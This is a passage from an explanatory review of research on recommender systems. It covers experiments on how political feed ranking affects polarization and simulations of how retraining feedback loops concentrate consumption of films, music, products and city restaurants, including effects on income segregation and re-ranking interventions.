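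A longer experiment, begun during the 2024 election campaign, helps to test the possible explanations. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to alter the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. Their 9,386 participants saw either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured compassionate and well-reasoned posts and moved insults down, and another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

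| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Hostility between parties | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranking off, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking off, X | 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking on, X | 7 weeks | No significant change | More conservative |
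| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X | 7 days | Lower | – |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | Up to 6 months | Slightly lower | – |

One week was enough to change feelings on X, while three months on Facebook and Instagram were not, so the length of the experiments is a poor explanation for the different results. The platform isn't a sufficient explanation either, because switching ranking off had no effect on either X or Meta's platforms. Switching ranking on may still affect people differently on X, but the Meta experiment did not test that.

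The outcome measured explains part of the difference. Even on X, turning on the ranked feed changed opinions about current events but not hostility between the parties, which may be slower to change. Beliefs about other people may also change more easily than hostility does. William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that users whose feed favoured engaging posts overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party.

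Results also depend on what researchers remove from the feed. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues instead targeted only the posts they expected to cause hostility.

Some effects may also be too small to detect. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the effect on polarization with a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations, so their experiment could easily have missed a change as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

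Gauthier and colleagues propose a further explanation, that some effects of ranking persist after people switch it off. If the ranked feed leads someone to follow a conservative activist, they will still see that activist's posts after returning to the chronological feed. In the experiment, people who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off did not significantly change whom they followed. If so, switching ranking off would be a poor test of how it had already affected people.

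This account fits the results, but it probably isn't complete. Only about one in ten people who had been using the ranked feed followed any conservative account, so new follows can't explain why opinions persisted among the rest. The people who switched ranking on had earlier chosen the chronological feed, and were older, better educated and keener on news than other users. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the two groups may differ in ways the survey did not measure. Many of the people who switched had probably used the ranked feed before, since it was the default, so the experiment may not show the effect of using it for the first time.

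### The chronological feed as a baseline

The chronological feed, which most of these studies treat as what people would see without an algorithm's influence, favours accounts that post often, because it gives each account space in proportion to its number of posts. It also depends on whom people follow, and the ranked feed influences that choice. Huszár and colleagues add that people with chronological feeds see posts shared by people with ranked ones, so their comparison probably understates the effect of ranking.

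Whether ranking appears to isolate people from opposing views depends on the feed it is compared with. Solomon Messing points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that people in the Meta experiment saw less political content from like-minded sources in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. A ranked feed can still be one-sided even if it contains less like-minded content than a chronological one.

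The ranked feed can also change while it serves as the standard of comparison. During the 2020 experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed. University College Dublin says they were designed to make untrustworthy election news less visible. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued that the original study had not accounted for these changes. *Science* published their critique and a reply from the original researchers (Beckwith, 2024, *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*).

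The critique mainly weakens the finding that Facebook's ranking showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did, because the emergency changes may have caused part of that difference. It weakens the finding on attitudes less directly. Facebook's usual ranking might have affected attitudes more, but the experiment provides no evidence of this.

### Does engagement justify unequal amplification?

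Ranking might favour the right simply because people respond more to its posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) attributes a version of this argument to two 2023 papers, by Lam and co-authors and by Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West. They argue that algorithms largely reflect users' combined preferences, so an audit with automated accounts can't establish that the algorithm amplifies something unless it accounts for users' behaviour. Huszár and colleagues don't establish the cause, but suggest that parties' different strategies on Twitter may explain the gap.

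By contrast, the 2026 audit with AI agents argues that personal taste does not explain the skew, because ranking amplified right-leaning posts even for left-leaning accounts. This is good evidence that personalisation is not the only cause, but other users' engagement could still be responsible. If right-leaning posts attract more replies overall, a model that learns from those replies may show those posts to everyone.

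An outcome test like the one for Spotify's playlists could help separate these causes. If right-leaning posts got less engagement than left-leaning posts shown in the same position to similar users, the ranking would favour right-leaning posts beyond what engagement warrants. Researchers might obtain the data for such a test under the Digital Services Act. The test should make it easier to distinguish deliberate bias by the platform's owner, which Gauthier and colleagues do not rule out, from a ranking that responds to users' engagement.

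Even if engagement explained the entire skew, the skew might not be justified. Milli and colleagues found that users did not want the political posts that ranking selected for them. Brady argues that a feed should represent the whole conversation in a person's network, because a small minority produces most of the extreme posts and most of the engagement with them. His team's third feed on Bluesky reduced that minority's influence without assessing the content of posts. People enjoyed Bluesky more with this feed than with the one that favoured engaging posts.

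These objections give more support to the view that engagement-based ranking serves users poorly than to the view that it treats a party unfairly. In the study by Milli and colleagues, both left-leaning and right-leaning users felt worse about their opponents after reading posts from the ranked feed. To call a party's extra reach biased, a critic also has to say how much reach each party should have. Equal amplification is one standard, but it would preserve any advantage a party already had in the chronological feed.

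## Simulated long-run effects on media catalogues and city restaurants

The experiments on political feeds lasted from one week to six months, but a recommender that retrains every week could take years to stop showing a song or a restaurant. Offline evaluation can't detect such a slow effect, because it uses a fixed record of users' past choices.

Companies could run longer trials, but *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), a paper on industry practice, notes that they can run only a few at once, that each may be expensive, and that the results may not hold when conditions change. Ordinary A/B tests are also flawed for studying feedback loops, because both versions usually learn from the same data. If version A narrows what people play, version B trains partly on those narrower choices. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) calls this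 symbiosis bias and reports evidence of it from an experiment on a recommender with millions of users.

In a simulation, a program makes the users' choices, so researchers can give each algorithm its own data, run it through years of retraining and change one assumption at a time. But simulations rely on heavy assumptions and are limited in revealing unexpected effects, according to Pappalardo and colleagues.

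### One round of a simulation

Most simulations reproduce the feedback loop in rounds, and every step involves an assumption.

1. Researchers train a recommender on a real log, such as the plays of Mara and other listeners. They usually keep the users and items fixed, so no new songs come out.
2. The recommender gives each user a list. A song in 25th place can gain plays only if the list is that long.
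3. A choice model decides what each user does. With a probability called the adoption rate, the user picks something from the list, and otherwise chooses independently. Chaney (2021), in *Recommendation System Simulations*, discusses how hard it is to model items that people find outside the recommender, for instance through a friend.
4. The program adds these choices to the log as if real people had made them, and the researchers retrain the recommender. If they discard old data, an item that nobody has chosen lately drops out of the training data.

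### Fifty rounds of films, music and consumer goods

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, used this cycle to test whether two existing re-rankers keep reducing bias as a recommender retrains. Their data came from two MovieLens film datasets, Amazon music ratings and consumer reviews on Epinions. They ran eight algorithms, from simple neighbourhood methods to neural networks, for 50 rounds and repeated each simulation five times. In each round, every user got 30 recommendations and chose one at random, with each equally likely.

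Simulated users choose only from the system's suggestions, so these choices soon account for much of the data. After 50 rounds, they make up 34 percent of the larger film dataset, 59 percent of the Epinions data and 84 percent of the Amazon data.

Every algorithm concentrated choices on fewer items over time, except the neural recommender NeuMF on the smaller film dataset. If the system recommended items at random, an item on Epinions would gain about one choice per round on average, but the popularity of the recommended items rose much faster.

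On Epinions, a simple graph-based method called RP³β at first recommended many little-known products but moved towards popular ones after a few rounds, so a test at a single point in time could have been misleading. The most accurate algorithms tended to recommend less of the catalogue. Mult-VAE, a neural model, was a reasonable compromise, with medium to high accuracy and wide coverage.

The two re-rankers were xQuAD and Calibration. xQuAD promotes items other than the hits that account for 80 percent of all choices. Calibration matches the popularity of a user's recommendations to that of the user's past choices. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each method. On the larger film dataset, both reduced popularity bias throughout the 50 rounds, but only weights of 0.6 or 0.8 had a notable effect.

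On Epinions, where each user has chosen a much smaller part of the catalogue, the effect was sometimes small even at those weights. Holzleitner and colleagues also measured fairness by comparing how well the system retrieves the popular and the unpopular items that users chose. Fairness by this measure could get worse over time on Epinions when BPR was the recommender. Mult-VAE with xQuAD was the fairest combination on three of the four datasets.

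A re-ranker can therefore have a lasting effect if it is strong enough, the data is fairly dense and the underlying recommender suits it. However, the re-ranker stayed on in every round, so the simulation did not test whether little-known items would keep their audience after a service switched it off.

The simulated users choose at random from 30 items, so moving a film from 20th to first place makes no difference. A re-ranker can therefore help only by bringing new films into the list. On a real service, where people pay most attention to the top, both the bias and the benefit of re-ranking could be larger. The accuracy scores should also be read with caution, because the researchers drew the test data at random from the growing log, so the algorithms were increasingly predicting choices that their own lists had produced.

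### Restaurants in four American metropolitan areas

Any number of people can stream the same song, but a restaurant has a limited number of tables, and customers have to travel there. Recommending a restaurant to one person also changes who other customers encounter there. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, built these features into a simulation of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago.

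The researchers used phone location data from October 2016 to March 2017 and simulated 4,000 residents in each area except Chicago, where they simulated 8,000. They drew equal numbers of residents from four income groups, based on the median income of each resident's home neighbourhood. The simulation kept the dates and durations of residents' real trips and changed only where they went to eat. The researchers repeated the six-month schedule to cover about three years.

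For each food trip, the program drew a search radius from the distances that residents had travelled to places new to them. The recommender then listed up to 20 venues within that radius. To represent limited space, the program capped each venue's simulated weekly visits at 1.5 times the number that the same residents had actually made there in the corresponding week. In the main version, residents always followed the recommendations. The recommender retrained every week on the last four months of visits.

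The study has two main outcomes. The first is the share of venues that no simulated resident visited in the previous three months, out of those that residents had visited during the first four months of real data. The second is experienced income segregation, which measures how unevenly the people around a person are spread across the four income groups. The formula is

S = ⅔ × Σ|τ − ¼|

where τ is an income group's share of the time that customers spend at the places a person visits, weighted by how long that person stays at each. The sum runs over the four groups, so S is 0 for an even mix and 1 if the person meets only one group.

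Suppose Mara divides her time equally between a café and a diner. The lowest income group accounts for 70 percent of customers' time at the café and each of the other three groups for 10 percent. At the diner, the lowest income group accounts for 10 percent and each other group for 30 percent. The average mix across the two places is 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, so her S is ⅔ × 0.30 = 0.2. If an app leads her to spend all that time at the café, S rises to ⅔ × 0.90 = 0.6.

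The table gives the results for Boston, averaged over the last six months of the simulation. Accuracy comes from an ordinary offline test.

| Algorithm | Ranks venues by | Accuracy (NDCG) | Segregation | Unvisited, trained once | Unvisited, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| ItemKNN | Similarity to venues the person has visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
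| UserKNN | Visits of similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Markov | Everyone's usual next stop | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12.0% | 47.1% |
| Random choice | – | – | 0.163 | – | 3.0% |
| Real visits | – | – | 0.291 | – | – |

Across the four areas, these four algorithms left 21 to 71 percent of venues without simulated visitors. Retraining always caused more than half of the loss. Under UR-POI in Boston, for example, it caused 67 percent, or (45.8 − 15.1)/45.8. A venue that goes four months without a visit disappears from the training data, and the recommender stops suggesting it. The loss was smaller under LightGCN, a neural model that the team tested only in Boston, where it left 17.8 percent of venues unvisited.

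Venues in quiet neighbourhoods were the most likely to lose all their simulated visitors. Each additional standard deviation of neighbourhood activity was associated with 48 percent lower odds of this happening, compared with 8 percent lower odds for each standard deviation of income.

UR-POI, the most accurate algorithm, left people 15 to 21 percent more segregated than in their real visits. In Boston, the segregation score for residents of the poorest neighbourhoods, who were already the most segregated, rose from 0.360 to 0.413. But UserKNN and Markov made people less segregated than in their real visits by sending residents of different neighbourhoods to the same places, which is also why so many other venues lost their visitors. A city could therefore have restaurants with more mixed customers, but fewer restaurants in use.

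The 15 to 21 percent figure comes from an unusual recommender, UR-POI, which ranks only places that a person has already visited. In the main version everybody follows its recommendations, so nobody discovers a new restaurant. UR-POI scores well offline because people often return to the same places, but few diners need an app to find restaurants they already know. ItemKNN was only 4 to 5 percent less accurate and left segregation close to its real level. The result is a good argument against choosing an algorithm by offline accuracy alone, but much weaker evidence that existing restaurant apps increase segregation.

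### Promoting less popular restaurants

Weng and colleagues then tested a re-ranker called tail-boost, which gives each venue the score

(1 − λ) × original score + λ × bonus

The bonus is 1/log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited the venue in the last four months. The program first rescales the original scores and the bonuses to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the most popular venue within reach has an original score of 1 and a bonus of 0, while the least popular has a score of 0.6 and a bonus of 1. If λ is 0.35, the most popular venue gets 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.65 and the least popular gets 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.74, so the least popular venue ranks higher.

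For each algorithm, the team chose the strongest setting that reduced offline accuracy by no more than 15 percent. In Boston, the share of unvisited venues fell by 54 to 75 percent. Segregation fell by 4 to 14 percent under three algorithms and rose by 1 percent under Markov. Under UR-POI, segregation was still 13 percent above its real level. These figures come from one simulation per algorithm, but repeated runs at other settings also showed large reductions in unvisited venues.

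The accuracy limit measures how well the system predicts where people used to eat, not how much they would enjoy the new places. As a partial check on whether people would feel out of place, the team measured the share of a person's venues where their own income group accounts for at least half of the time other customers spend there. This share fell only under ItemKNN, by 8 percent.

xQuAD did much less for restaurants than for films. Depending on the algorithm and weight, it changed the number of unvisited venues by between −9 and +1 percent. Weng and colleagues explain that xQuAD matches each person's list to the share of less popular venues in that person's past, which is usually small. This fits its weak effect on the sparse Epinions data, since most residents have visited only a tiny part of a city's restaurants. The highest weight they report for xQuAD is 0.6, so a stronger setting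 might have done better. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) argues more generally that no fairness intervention helps under every kind of feedback.

The timing of an intervention may also matter. In the model used in *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025), users eventually settle on their favourites, after which no recommender can make the outcome fairer. Tail-boost ran from the start of the restaurant simulation, so the results don't show whether it could bring customers back to restaurants that had already lost them.

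### How much depends on the choice model

Few studies test whether their simulated users behave like real ones. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, compared 14 choice models with two years of real film ratings. For each of five recommenders, they checked which model best matched the genres each person went on to watch. The most successful model, in which people strongly prefer the top of the list, was the best fit for only 19 to 26 percent of users. Choosing at random from the list, the rule that Holzleitner and colleagues used, was the best fit for 2 to 4 percent.

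The average differences between models were small, however. With ItemKNN, the similarity between simulated and real genres was 0.871 for the best model and 0.850 for random choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual films were far harder to predict, and even the best combination of model and recommender matched at least one real choice in only about 4 percent of 30-day periods. A simulation may therefore describe broad tastes fairly well and still be wrong about which films gain or lose viewers. The comparison also isn't a full test of realism, because the real viewers had not seen the simulated recommendations.

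Fitting the model to each person does not solve the problem in the long run. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (2025), the same team fitted a model to six months of listening by people aged 12 to 25 and then simulated four more years. The actual younger listeners moved further from their early tastes than older ones did, but the simulation did not reproduce this difference. The restaurant study makes the even stronger assumption that residents repeat the same six-month schedule for three years.

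Weng and colleagues tested some of their assumptions. In Boston, the four algorithms ranked in the same order by segregation when residents followed only 25, 50 or 75 percent of recommendations, and when venues had less space or unlimited space. Fewer venues lost all their visitors when people followed recommendations less often. This ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentage of venues left without visitors, which would be lower on a service that people use only occasionally.

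The choice of comparison can also reverse a conclusion. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, reported that the feedback loop made each person's purchases on Amazon more varied. Four months later, in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), they reported that this held only when comparing different adoption rates at the end of the simulation, and that at any given adoption rate, people's consumption became less varied over time.

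The rates they tested include zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so recommendations can't be the only cause of the decline. Some of the decline may come from the choice model, which draws 40 percent of the options for an independent choice from items the user has often bought before. Weng and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each algorithm with a version trained only once, which isolates the effect of retraining.

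A small change to a metric can alter a simulation's findings. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) reproduced a simulation of whether recommenders make people's choices more alike. The original study compared pairs of users whom the algorithm rated as similar, and found that every recommender made their behaviour more alike than an ideal system would. When Winecoff and colleagues changed one line of code to pair users by their true tastes instead, two of the recommenders made behaviour less alike than the ideal system did.

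### Lost visits and closed restaurants

Many "unvisited" restaurants may still have customers, even within the simulation. They have lost every simulated visitor, but the location data also covers 65,525 to 290,977 other people per area, whose real visits continue unchanged throughout.

Some venues would also go unvisited by chance. A small café that averages one visit every three months from the sampled residents would have none in about 37 percent of three-month periods if visits were random. Weng and colleagues do not report how many venues went unvisited for three months in the real data, so it is unclear how much of the loss is above the normal level. The 3 percent under random choice does not show that normal level, because random choice sends more people to little-known places than go there in reality.

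The simulation also leaves out new restaurants and the ways owners can respond to falling sales, such as cutting prices, advertising or attracting people walking past. But a restaurant can fail after losing a fifth of its sales, so a real one may close long before its last customer leaves. The share of unvisited venues could therefore overestimate or underestimate closures.

The segregation figure has a similar gap. Two people count towards each other's mix if they use the same restaurant in the same three months, even if one comes for breakfast and the other for dinner. The simulation does not model whether they ever talk or whether the mixing improves anyone's prospects.

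Live experiments could test part of this. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a design that splits the catalogue as well as the users, for instance by letting 5 percent of users explore 5 percent of the items. Each version of the recommender then has its own items, so researchers can count how many gain an audience. The study made these counts over seven days and three months. In *Online Matching* (2023), a similar experiment promoted recently uploaded videos, and overall user engagement fell by only 0.05 percent. A music service could run such a test for several years and compare the number of songs that still have listeners with the number a simulation predicts.

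Restaurants are harder to split, because customers with different versions of an app still meet in the same places. A platform would have to assign each city a single version. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) mentions an experiment that assigned versions by country for a similar reason. Researchers would need the platform's records of its recommendations and which ones people followed, each restaurant's bookings or card payments, and business licences or tax records that show closures. To measure segregation, they would also need location data linked to neighbourhood income.

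A cheaper test could use existing records. The location data for the restaurant study ends in March 2017, so researchers could check which venues had closed by early 2020, before the pandemic. If the venues that lost their visitors in the simulation closed more often than others that had started with equally few customers, the simulation would have some power to predict real closures.
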